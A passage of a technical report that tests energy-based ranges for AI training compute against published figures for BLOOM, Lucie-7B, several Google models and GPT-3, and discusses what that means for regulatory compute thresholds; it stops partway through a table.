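# Testing energy-based estimates of AI training compute against published training runs

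## How electricity use is turned into a range of possible training compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Training a large model takes so many operations that people count them in powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, so lawmakers have written compute thresholds into law. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. In the EU, a model above the threshold can count as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models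 to pass the EU threshold within months.

Developers supply the figures that determine whether a model falls above or below a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let each developer choose how to estimate its compute, so long as the result is, in the developer's judgement, accurate to within 30%. Most laboratories keep their figures secret for competitive reasons, but on December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks, Anthropic has also favoured a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs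 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned on November 30 that a threshold of 10²⁵ could burden smaller companies, and he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷. The two statements are compatible, since McCandlish spoke of most Claude models and Sacks of the leading models, but outsiders have very little evidence with which to check either.

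Accurate estimates of training compute would matter more under a treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider agreements between states that cap the size of training runs, and note that a state may see a strategic advantage in breaking the cap. They propose, among other mechanisms, "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips do and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared runs.

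Electricity use could provide an independent check on training compute because chips need power to run, and a large data center receives that power through a connection that someone else can meter. A few developers have published the compute used in their training runs along with energy or chip time, which is enough to test how precisely compute can be estimated from electricity use.

### From energy to operations

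The calculation starts with the electricity that a data center takes in during a training run. Cooling and power conversion use part of it, and the rest goes to the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data center's total energy divided by the energy reaching its computing equipment, so it cannot be lower than 1. Dividing the total energy by the PUE gives the energy that went into the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a note on how that research institute fills gaps in its data on AI computing clusters, puts the average PUE for specialised AI data centers at 1.14 in 2023, against 1.43 for American data centers in general. Using 1.43 where 1.14 was right would put the result off by about a quarter, which is a minor error compared with those in later steps.

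That energy ran servers, each containing several accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs) as well as ordinary processors, memory and fans. A server's average power divided by its number of accelerators is the system power per accelerator. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing the energy in joules by this power in watts gives accelerator-seconds, the number of accelerators the developer used multiplied by the seconds each was in use. Dividing by 3,600 gives accelerator-hours, which developers usually publish as GPU-hours.

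In each of those seconds an accelerator can perform only so many operations. Manufacturers publish this peak speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. For Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* gives 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. No training run keeps that up. Chips wait for numbers to arrive from memory or for results from other chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* adds that not every workload divides neatly enough to keep all of a chip's cores busy. Utilisation is the useful compute of a run divided by what the same chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. With that last factor the formula is complete:

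FLOP = energy ÷ PUE ÷ system power per accelerator × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The second half of the calculation is standard practice. The European Commission accepts nearly the same product, the number of chips times duration times peak speed times utilisation, as one of two ways for developers to estimate their own compute. Outsiders often don't know the number of chips or the duration, as a developer would, so the calculation replaces both with the energy figure divided by PUE and by system power.

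### A ceiling, and two ranges below it

An outsider who has an electricity figure, a PUE and the name of the chip can look up the chip's peak speed, but still doesn't know the system power or utilisation. These two unknowns affect the two ends of the range differently.

At the upper end there is a firm limit. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains a short proof for a single training step. A chip that must perform C operations and can do no more than F per second needs at least C ÷ F seconds. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the step costs at least power × C ÷ F. Turned round, the same inequality gives the most computation that a given amount of energy can pay for:

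FLOP ≤ energy at the equipment × peak FLOP/s ÷ power

The ceiling comes from the formula above, with utilisation set to 100% and power set to the lowest plausible figure, because the less power each accelerator draws, the more accelerator-seconds the same energy provides. An operator who ran the chips near peak speed on less power than the outsider thought possible could therefore exceed the ceiling.

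Electricity use alone sets no comparable lower limit on training compute. Chips draw power while they wait, and a cluster that crashes and repeats a day's work uses electricity for that work twice. In principle, a data center could use any amount of electricity and train nothing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reaches a related result for hidden computation, which power measurements can only narrow to a range. A useful lower limit requires assuming that the developer kept its chips reasonably busy. Accelerators are expensive, so this is sensible for a company training a model in earnest, but the assumption rests on economics and engineering, not physical law.

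The same two ranges serve for every case in the sections that follow.

The chip-known range applies when energy, PUE and chip model are public. It covers system power per accelerator from half to twice the chip's rated power (the manufacturer's thermal design power, or TDP, in watts) and utilisation from 20% to 60%. The hours-known range applies when accelerator-hours and chip model are public, and varies only utilisation, again from 20% to 60%.

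These limits are this report's own choice, and others are defensible. Twice the rated power allows for the electricity that the rest of the server draws. Epoch AI multiplies rated power by 1.82 to estimate the peak demand of H100 clusters before adding cooling. Half the rated power allows for chips that spend much of the run below their rating. The published utilisation rates that Epoch AI lists for large models range from about 25% to just over 60%.

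The width of a range is its top divided by its bottom. For the chip-known range it helps to define a reference amount R, the FLOP that would result if every accelerator ran at peak speed and its share of the server drew exactly the rated power:

R = energy ÷ PUE ÷ rated power × peak FLOP/s

The low end of the range assumes 20% utilisation and twice the rated power, which gives 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 R. The high end assumes 60% utilisation and half the rated power, which gives 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 R. The high end is therefore 12 times the low end, with a factor of 4 from power and a factor of 3 from utilisation. The ceiling is 2 R, which would require full utilisation at half the rated power. Both ends are somewhat extreme because chips usually draw more power at higher utilisation, and each end assumes the opposite.

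When a developer publishes accelerator-hours, the energy, the PUE and the system power drop out of the formula, and the width of the range falls to 3. The energy figure can still serve as a check. Dividing the energy at the equipment by the accelerator-hours gives the average power per accelerator. If that is less than half or more than twice the rated power, either the hours or the energy figure is suspect.

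Not knowing which chip was used widens the range further, because newer chips do more computation per joule. For future systems, Epoch AI assumes that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.26 a year. At that pace, four years of uncertainty about a chip's age would add a further factor of about 2.5.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a data center with a PUE of 1.25 uses 1,250 megawatt-hours on a training run. Each chip has a rated power of 500 watts and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

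Dividing by the PUE leaves 1,000 megawatt-hours at the equipment, or 3.6 × 10¹² joules. At 500 watts per accelerator, that energy would supply 7.2 × 10⁹ accelerator-seconds, or two million accelerator-hours. Multiplying by the peak speed gives R = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer also publishes a total of 1.25 million accelerator-hours, the average power per accelerator was 800 watts, or 1.6 times the rating, which passes the check on the hours. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

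| What the outsider uses | Assumptions | Possible training compute (FLOP) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, PUE, chip | Power at least half the rating, any utilisation | 0 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ | No finite width |
| Energy, PUE, chip (chip-known range) | Power half to twice the rating, utilisation 20% to 60% | 7.2 × 10²³ to 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| Accelerator-hours, chip (hours-known range) | Utilisation 20% to 60% | 9.0 × 10²³ to 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 |

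The EU threshold of 10²⁵ lies between the top of the chip-known range and the ceiling. An inspector who knew only the electricity use could conclude that this run was below the threshold only by trusting the 60% limit on utilisation. If the chips drew half their rated power, a utilisation of 70% would put the run over the threshold. An inspector who also knew the hours could rule this out, because even at full speed the chips could not have reached half of 10²⁵.

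A width of 12 is coarse for a regulator, because a developer whose run was at the top of its chip-known range could declare one twelfth of the real figure and still be within the range. The European Commission allows developers an error of 30% either way, which corresponds to a width of about 1.9, so even the hours-known range is wider than the Commission's tolerance. Energy limits of this kind can therefore expose only large misstatements.

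### Useful compute and executed compute

The declared figure on the other side of the comparison usually comes from a rule of thumb:

useful compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is the number of FLOP used per parameter to train on each token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and predicts the next one, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how to adjust the parameters. It requires two calculations for each layer, one for the error with respect to the layer's input and one for the error with respect to its parameters. Each takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter.

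If the invented run trained a model of 50 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, its useful compute was 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² = 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure lies inside both ranges and implies a utilisation of one third.

The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only the active parameters count. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* cites DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Using the total in the rule would overstate its compute by a factor of 18, which is more than the full width of the range when the chip is known. The rule understates compute for very long training texts because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others, which grows with the square of the text's length.

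The chips may also do more arithmetic than the rule counts. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, known as activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Developers often discard many of them and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter and token, which raises the total by a third, from 6 to about 8. Executed compute is all the arithmetic the chips perform, including this repeated work. Engineers therefore use two efficiency figures. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) compares useful compute with peak speed, and hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) compares executed compute with peak speed. Utilisation in the formula above means MFU. With full recomputation, the invented run would have executed 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its HFU would have been 44% while its MFU stayed at 33%.

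Electricity use reflects executed compute, while the legal figure is closer to useful compute, because the European Commission's guidelines let developers leave recomputation out of their count. Suppose a developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that repeated every forward pass once. Its chips executed about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an inspector who counted chip operations would find a third more than the developer declared, even if there were no hidden run. Recomputation also slightly lowers the upper limit on useful compute. If a quarter of all executed operations are repeats, useful compute cannot exceed 75% of peak, even on chips that are never idle.

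### Which peak speed

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply. On the H100, the 8-bit peak is about twice the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer that switches its training from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can perform up to twice as many countable FLOP in the same chip time. An outsider who does not know the format has to allow for both, which doubles the widths of the ranges from 12 to 24 and from 3 to 6. Real runs often mix formats, so the right peak is somewhere in between.

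Two more mistakes in reading data sheets can each change the result by a factor of two without any visible sign of an error. Nvidia lists some speeds that assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic and, according to Epoch AI, matters only for running finished models. Some researchers also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while manufacturers count them as two.

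### When agreement counts as a test

A declared compute figure that falls inside the range supports the method only if it could have fallen outside, which depends on where the published numbers came from.

The energy has to be metered, meaning it comes from power readings taken during the run. Many developers instead publish calculated energy, which is accelerator-hours multiplied by an assumed power, often the chip's rated power. The compute has to be calculated from the model and its data, using the rule of 6 or a more exact count of the same kind, not from chip time multiplied by an assumed utilisation.

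The energy and compute figures also have to cover the same period and equipment, and it is easy to break this condition by accident. Under the guidelines, developers of the largest models should include fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, even data they later discarded, but leave out evaluations and exploratory experiments. A meter on the cluster records the energy used for all of these. When the energy figure covers more activity than the compute figure, the declared compute falls towards the bottom of the range. When it covers less, the declared compute rises and may exceed the range. McCandlish's statement left it unclear what the 10²⁶ figure covered. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that only a later remark on Twitter established that it includes post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run.

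A few lines of algebra show why chip time must not be behind both figures. Let H be the accelerator-seconds of a run, F the peak speed and T the rated power. Suppose the developer assumes a power p and a utilisation u, and publishes

energy = H × p × PUE

compute = H × F × u

An outsider takes the energy figure and works out the reference amount:

R = energy ÷ PUE ÷ T × F = H × F × p ÷ T

Dividing the declared compute by R gives

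compute ÷ R = u × T ÷ p

The accelerator-seconds and the peak speed cancel, so whether the declared figure falls between 0.1 R and 1.2 R depends only on the power and utilisation that the developer assumed. If it assumed the rated power, so that p = T, then every utilisation from 10% to 100% passes. Even if the developer had miscounted its hours tenfold, its energy and compute figures would be wrong by the same factor and would still agree.

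The European Commission's guidelines include a compute figure of this type for an unnamed language model with one billion parameters. The Commission multiplies 370,000 GPU-hours by the H100's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is a reasonable estimate, but if the developer had also published an energy figure calculated from the same 370,000 hours at rated power, the declared compute would be half of R regardless of what happened in the data center.

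Mixed cases are common and still provide some information. If a developer calculates energy from accelerator-hours but compute from parameters and tokens, the comparison tests the accelerator-hours. The energy figure adds no information beyond those hours, so the hours-known range is the right one to use. If the developer meters energy but calculates compute from accelerator-hours, the comparison tests whether the meter readings and the hours imply a plausible power per accelerator. It does not test the developer's assumed utilisation.

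## BLOOM: one training run with several energy figures

BLOOM is a language model that BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained between March and July 2022. It is small by 2026 standards, but few developers have disclosed as much about a single run. BigScience released the model, its training logs and its GPU-hours, and three researchers measured the machines' power draw. From these sources, an outsider can derive at least four energy totals for the run, ranging from 307 to 690 megawatt-hours.

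The run took place on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, describe 48 servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, or 384 GPUs, which worked for 1,082,990 GPU-hours. The model is dense and has 176.2 billion parameters. Its training text contained about 341 billion tokens. While the run was under way, new research suggested that large models needed more text, so the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated data, for a total of 366 billion. The rule of 6 then gives

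useful compute ≈ 6 × 1.762 × 10¹¹ × 3.66 × 10¹¹ = 3.87 × 10²³ FLOP

Anyone can download BLOOM and count its parameters. The token count rests on the team's word and its logs.

### Where the 433 megawatt-hours come from

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) lists the total energy used in training as 433,196 kilowatt-hours, the best-known energy figure for BLOOM. This figure is calculated by multiplying 1,082,990 GPU-hours by the A100's rated power of 400 watts. Luccioni and colleagues used the rated power because they could not track power over the whole run and GPU utilisation was close to 100%. Utilisation in that sense usually means the share of time in which a chip is doing anything, so the chips could still have been running well below peak speed.

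Since the 433 megawatt-hours come from the GPU-hours, the hours-known range applies. In 1,082,990 hours at the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.22 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Utilisation of 20% to 60% gives a range of 2.4 × 10²³ to 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP. BLOOM's useful compute is within this range, at 32% utilisation. This counts as a test because the useful compute is calculated from parameters and tokens, which do not depend on the hours. A declared compute figure 40% lower or twice as high would have fallen outside the range.

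The hours and tokens may not cover exactly the same period, though. BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, a set of working notes on the run, records about 325 billion tokens by June 28. At the speed logged there, the remaining 41 billion tokens would have taken another 109,000 GPU-hours. That would bring the total to about 1.11 million GPU-hours, 3% above the published number, which is too little to matter in a range with a width of 3.

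### What the machines drew

Luccioni and colleagues also measured power on the A100 partition, the section of Jean Zay that holds these GPUs. With only the network, storage and cooling running, it drew 27 kilowatts. Switching on the servers and leaving them idle added 64 kilowatts. Training BLOOM added another 109 kilowatts, which the researchers call dynamic consumption, for a total of 200.

The servers alone drew 173 kilowatts, or about 450 watts for each of the 384 working GPUs. The partition also had 32 GPUs in reserve, and if the measurement included them, the average per installed GPU was 8% lower. Either way, the average was close to the GPU's rated power and well inside the 200 to 800 watts that the chip-known range allows for an A100. Luccioni and colleagues describe rated power as an upper bound on what a GPU draws. It was about 11% below what the servers drew per working GPU, because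 it leaves out the processors, memory and fans.

To convert power to energy, the researchers divided the GPU-hours by 384 to get 2,820 hours, which is 18 hours less than the published duration of 118 days, 5 hours and 41 minutes. Multiplying the measured 109 kilowatts of dynamic power by 2,820 hours gives 307 megawatt-hours. This total covers only what the servers drew beyond idling, so it understates the electricity that the training needed. The full 200 kilowatts give 564 megawatt-hours for the whole partition, or 568 over the published duration. This is the available total closest to what an electricity meter would have shown, but it is still a power reading multiplied by hours, and nobody metered the whole run.

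The study's own total, 690 megawatt-hours, is higher than either. It adds 257 megawatt-hours for infrastructure and idle consumption (27 and 64 kilowatts, respectively) to the 433 calculated from rated power. These two parts overlap, because a GPU's rated power covers everything the chip draws under load, including its idle draw, and the measured 64 kilowatts also include idle GPUs. Over 2,820 hours, 690 megawatt-hours would mean an average of 245 kilowatts, but the partition drew 200 while training BLOOM.

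Mixing the two methods can produce even larger errors. InExtenso (2024), a French research project, uses the Jean Zay measurements in a tutorial on calculating the footprint of computing jobs. The tutorial multiplies a job's energy by 1.834, the ratio of total to dynamic power, to scale it up to the data center's energy. This is sound when the job's energy is measured above idle, but the tutorial also lets users estimate it from rated power. For BLOOM, applying the ratio to that estimate would give 794 megawatt-hours, 41% more than the measured total.

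BLOOM's own paper may contain a similar error. Le Scao and colleagues attribute 45 tonnes of carbon dioxide to idle consumption, while Luccioni and colleagues attribute 14.6 tonnes. At the 57 grams per kilowatt-hour that both papers use, 45 tonnes correspond to about 790 megawatt-hours. That would require 280 kilowatts of idle power in a partition that drew 200 kilowatts while working. Multiplying the 24.7 tonnes for calculated training energy by the same ratio of 1.83 also gives 45 tonnes. The most likely explanation is that someone scaled the training energy up to a total, labelled that total as idle energy, and then added the training energy again.

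### Four totals, four ranges

The chip-known range uses energy totals that exclude cooling and other overhead. The measured dynamic total and the total calculated from rated power contain no separate allowance for overhead, so both can be used unchanged. Dividing the 433 megawatt-hours by Jean Zay's PUE of 1.2 would remove cooling that was never included and lower the whole range by 17%. The other two totals include the 27 kilowatts of infrastructure, so they should be divided by the PUE once.

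The published PUE does not quite fit the power measurements. Dividing the total of 200 kilowatts by the PUE of 1.2 leaves 167 kilowatts for the computing equipment, but the servers alone drew 173. Subtracting the 27 kilowatts of infrastructure instead would raise the energy at the equipment by 4%, from 470 to 488 megawatt-hours. Luccioni and colleagues correctly object that PUE does not capture idle consumption, but the formula for training compute already accounts for it in the system power per accelerator. Idle servers are computing equipment, so their electricity should stay in the energy figure.

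The ranges below are new arithmetic on the published inputs. Neither BigScience nor Luccioni and colleagues calculated them.

| Energy total | MWh | MWh at the equipment | Watts per GPU | Chip-known range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured dynamic power × hours | 307 | 307 | 284 | 8.6 × 10²² to 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
| GPU-hours × rated power | 433 | 433 | 400 | 1.2 × 10²³ to 1.46 × 10²⁴ |
| Measured power of whole partition × hours | 564 | 470 | 434 | 1.3 × 10²³ to 1.58 × 10²⁴ |
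| Calculated GPU energy + measured idle and infrastructure | 690 | 575 | 531 | 1.6 × 10²³ to 1.94 × 10²⁴ |

BLOOM's 3.87 × 10²³ FLOP lies inside all four ranges. The choice of energy total shifts both ends of the range by a factor of up to 1.9, but the top of the range is 12 times the bottom, so the run passes with any of these totals. This result reflects the looseness of the range more than the quality of the energy data. With the whole-partition total, BigScience could have declared a third of its real compute, or four times its real compute, and still have passed.

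The choice matters more to an outsider who sees a single number labelled "energy used" with no description of how the developer arrived at it. To be safe, that person would have to allow for everything from the bottom of the lowest range to the top of the highest, which would increase the width from 12 to 22. The developer could remove this extra uncertainty with one sentence stating what the total includes.

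### Reported speed and useful compute

BigScience put the training speed at about 150 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, and Le Scao and colleagues report 156 trillion in the fastest configuration, half of the A100's peak. Useful compute divided by total GPU time is only 99 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. An outsider who multiplied the reported speed by the GPU-hours would get 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 50% more than the model and its data required.

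Most of the gap comes from recomputation, the repeated forward pass that saves memory. According to BigScience's notes, the reported speed includes it, counting 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual 6. This can be checked against a log entry from the end of June, when one training step processed 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.19 million tokens, in 104.7 seconds, and the software reported 149.8 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. With 384 GPUs, the factor of 6 gives 110 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for that step, and the factor of 8 gives 147 trillion. The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which would account for about the remaining 2% at this sequence length.

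Recomputation explains why a normal step shows 150 trillion FLOP/s when only 110 trillion are useful, but not why the whole run averaged 99 trillion. At the pace of a normal step, training on 366 billion tokens would have taken about 2,540 hours, while the published GPU-hours correspond to 2,820 hours.

Breakdowns account for part of the missing time. Hugging Face, whose engineers ran much of the project, reports in *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* that one or two GPUs failed each week. The team saved its progress every three hours, so each crash lost about an hour and a half of work on average, or 25 to 50 hours over the run. Several other problems, including a software bug and full disks, stopped training for five to ten hours at a time.

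The run also began slowly because the team used smaller batches of text early in training, which left many GPUs waiting for others to finish. BigScience's notes list a starting speed of 73 trillion FLOP/s and a plan to enlarge the batches over roughly the first 20 billion tokens. Staying at that speed for the whole phase would have added 145 hours, but the speed rose as the batches grew, so the actual delay was shorter. Breakdowns and the slow start can explain much of the 280 missing hours, though probably not all of them.

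Servers draw full power when they repeat work after a crash, but closer to idle power while they wait for a repair. At Jean Zay, idle power was still 64 kilowatts, more than a third of the 173 kilowatts the servers drew at full power.

### The rest of the project

Everything so far concerns the final training run. BigScience also trained smaller models, compared designs and ran evaluations on Jean Zay. Luccioni and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 1,163 megawatt-hours. They calculated this total too, from 3.46 million GPU-hours, most of them on the older V100 chip. The final run accounted for 37% of both the energy and the emissions.

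The largest other item was a model with 104 billion parameters, which used 267 megawatt-hours, or 23% of the total. Hugging Face describes months of work on it as "a complete failure" because the training kept becoming unstable. The team learned from this which number format to use for BLOOM. The work's metered electricity use would look much like that of successful training.

Suppose an inspector had only the project's total energy and assumed that all of it went into training BLOOM on A100s. The chip-known range would be 3.3 × 10²³ to 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its upper end would be ten times the final run's compute. The declared figure would be barely above the lower end. If the equipment had used 19% more energy, the declared figure would fall below the range, and measured server power on the A100 partition was 13% above the rating used to estimate the project total. A developer that had correctly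 excluded its exploratory experiments could therefore appear to have understated its compute. An inspector would need the energy for each job, or at least a list of jobs with their GPU-hours.

### A later model on the same supercomputer

Jean Zay has since added newer chips, and one model trained on them falls below both ranges. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, used electricity monitoring of the H100 partition from the last 273 days of 2025, scaled up to a full year. The computing and storage equipment used 8,512 megawatt-hours over 11.39 million GPU-hours, an average of 747 watts per GPU in use, with a PUE of 1.21. This average is 7% above the H100's 700-watt rating, so the assumption about power holds comfortably, as it did for the A100s.

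The assumption about utilisation does not hold for Lucie, a dense model with seven billion parameters whose training used 574,564 GPU-hours. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gives about 3.1 trillion tokens for the main phase of training (one caption gives the count in billions, but the tables show trillions). Useful compute was therefore about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of what the chips could have done at peak speed. The hours-known range starts at 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times the useful compute. Lucie's share of the partition's electricity comes to about 430 megawatt-hours, and the chip-known range for that amount starts at 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

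The electricity data cover the whole partition, not just Lucie's run, so the energy comparison is approximate. The hours are specific to Lucie. Léobet and colleagues say they correspond to the documented training campaign, but give no separate figures for failed runs. Inefficient software or hours spent on work that never reached the final model could explain the shortfall. Whatever the cause, an outsider who relied on the 20% minimum would have concluded that Lucie took at least three times as much compute as it did.

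## Google's measurements of its own models and GPT-3

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, reports energy and compute figures for six projects on three kinds of chip. Five of the projects are language models. Four of these are Google's: T5, a general-purpose text model; Meena, a chatbot; GShard-600B, a translation model; and Switch Transformer. The fifth is OpenAI's GPT-3. The sixth project is a neural architecture search, in which Google trained thousands of small candidate models to find a better design, the Evolved Transformer.

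For its own runs, Google knew the number of chips and the training time. It measured the system power and used profiling software to measure the speed. For GPT-3, OpenAI told the researchers the speed, the power and the PUE, and the researchers took the number of GPUs from an Nvidia press release.

| Run | Chips | Days | System power per chip (W) | PUE | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP | MWh |
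|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 512 TPU v3 | 20 | 310 | 1.12 | 45.6 | 4.05 × 10²² | 85.7 |
| Meena | 1,024 TPU v3 | 30 | 289 | 1.09 | 42.3 | 1.12 × 10²³ | 232 |
| GShard-600B | 1,024 TPU v3 | 3.1 | 288 | 1.09 | 48.0 | 1.33 × 10²² | 24.1 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,024 TPU v3 | 27 | 245 | 1.10 | 34.4 | 8.22 × 10²² | 179 |
| Evolved Transformer search | 200 TPU v2 | 6.8 | 208 | 1.10 | 24.8 | 2.91 × 10²¹ | 7.5 |
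| GPT-3 | 10,000 V100 | 14.8 | 330 | 1.10 | 24.6 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1,287 |

All these runs date from 2018 to 2020, and the largest is about a thirtieth of the EU threshold. They are useful because the study gives every factor in the formula, so readers can see which assumption is responsible when a range fits badly.

### GPT-3 worked through

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a GPU with a rated power of 300 watts and a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the training energy of 1,287 megawatt-hours by the PUE of 1.10 leaves 1,170 megawatt-hours for the computing equipment, or 4.21 × 10¹² joules. That energy would run one chip at 300 watts for 1.40 × 10¹⁰ seconds, and multiplying by the peak speed gives a reference amount R of 1.76 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip-known range therefore runs from 1.8 × 10²³ to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The disclosed 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP is near the bottom of that range.

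The hours-known range gives a different result. Ten thousand GPUs running for 14.8 days amount to 3.55 million GPU-hours, in which the chips could have performed 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed. Utilisation of 20% to 60% gives a range of 3.2 × 10²³ to 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The disclosed figure is 2% below the lower end because utilisation was only 19.7%. Such low utilisation is plausible for so many chips. *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Nvidia engineers and others in which about 1,500 V100s, with the work divided well among them, reached 47% on a model of GPT-3's size.

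Neither comparison tests OpenAI's compute figure, because the energy figure is derived from it. Patterson and colleagues explain in an appendix that they had no training time for GPT-3. They took the published 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and divided it by the speed OpenAI had given them. The whole calculation is short enough to repeat:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.28 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, or 3.55 million GPU-hours

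3.55 million GPU-hours × 330 W × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh

The 10,000 GPUs do not affect the result, since half as many chips would simply have needed twice as long.

The compute figure has a sound basis. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI calculated it as 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens. This leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which OpenAI estimated at usually less than 10% of the total. The conversion to GPU-hours is less reliable. If OpenAI's 24.6 trillion FLOP/s included recomputation, as BLOOM's reported speed did, the run needed up to a third more GPU-hours and electricity than the published figures.

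For GPT-3, the system power was 1.1 times the chip's rating, well within the assumed limits. Training ran at slightly under 20% of peak speed, which shows that a developer could train a leading model at that speed in 2020.

### The Google runs

The ranges below were calculated for this report from the published inputs, using peak speeds of 123 trillion FLOP/s for the TPU v3 and 46 trillion FLOP/s for the TPU v2.

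| Run | Utilisation | Chip-known range (FLOP) | Hours-known range (FLOP) | Disclosed FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 37% | 7.5 × 10²¹ to 9.0 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²² | 4.05 × 10²² |
| Meena | 34% | 2.1 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²² to 2.0 × 10²³ | 1.12 × 10²³ |
| GShard-600B | 39% | 2.2 × 10²¹ to 2.6 × 10²² | 6.7 × 10²¹ to 2.0 × 10²² | 1.33 × 10²² |
| Switch Transformer | 28% | 1.6 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²² to 1.8 × 10²³ | 8.22 × 10²² |
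| Evolved Transformer search | 54% | 4.0 × 10²⁰ to 4.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ to 3.2 × 10²¹ | 2.91 × 10²¹ |

All five disclosed figures lie inside both ranges. In the chip-known range, Google's models fall between 0.51 R and 0.72 R, roughly three to four times as high as GPT-3's 0.18 R. Relative to their data-sheet efficiency, Google's TPUs therefore did about three times as much computation per unit of electricity as OpenAI's V100s. The TPUs ran closer to their peak speed and drew less than their rated power.

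### Rated power and actual power

The TPU v3 is rated at 450 watts, but the systems drew only 245 to 310 watts per chip, even with host processors, memory and fans included. The V100 systems drew 330 watts per chip, 30 more than the chip's rating. Patterson and colleagues trace the difference to the design of the chips. Nvidia's GPUs adjust their clock speed and voltage, and raise the speed when there is power to spare, so their average draw is close to the rating. The TPU v2 and v3 have no such mechanism and stay well below their ratings. The power used by the rest of the server then brings the V100 system's total above the chip's rating.

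An outsider might be tempted to use the rated power as if it were the actual power, and vary only utilisation. This would narrow the chip-known range from a width of 12 to 3, at the cost of missing half the runs:

| Run | System power ÷ rated power | Range at rated power (FLOP) | Position of disclosed FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.69 | 1.5 × 10²² to 4.5 × 10²² | Inside |
| Meena | 0.64 | 4.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²³ | Inside |
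| GShard-600B | 0.64 | 4.4 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10²² | 2% above the top |
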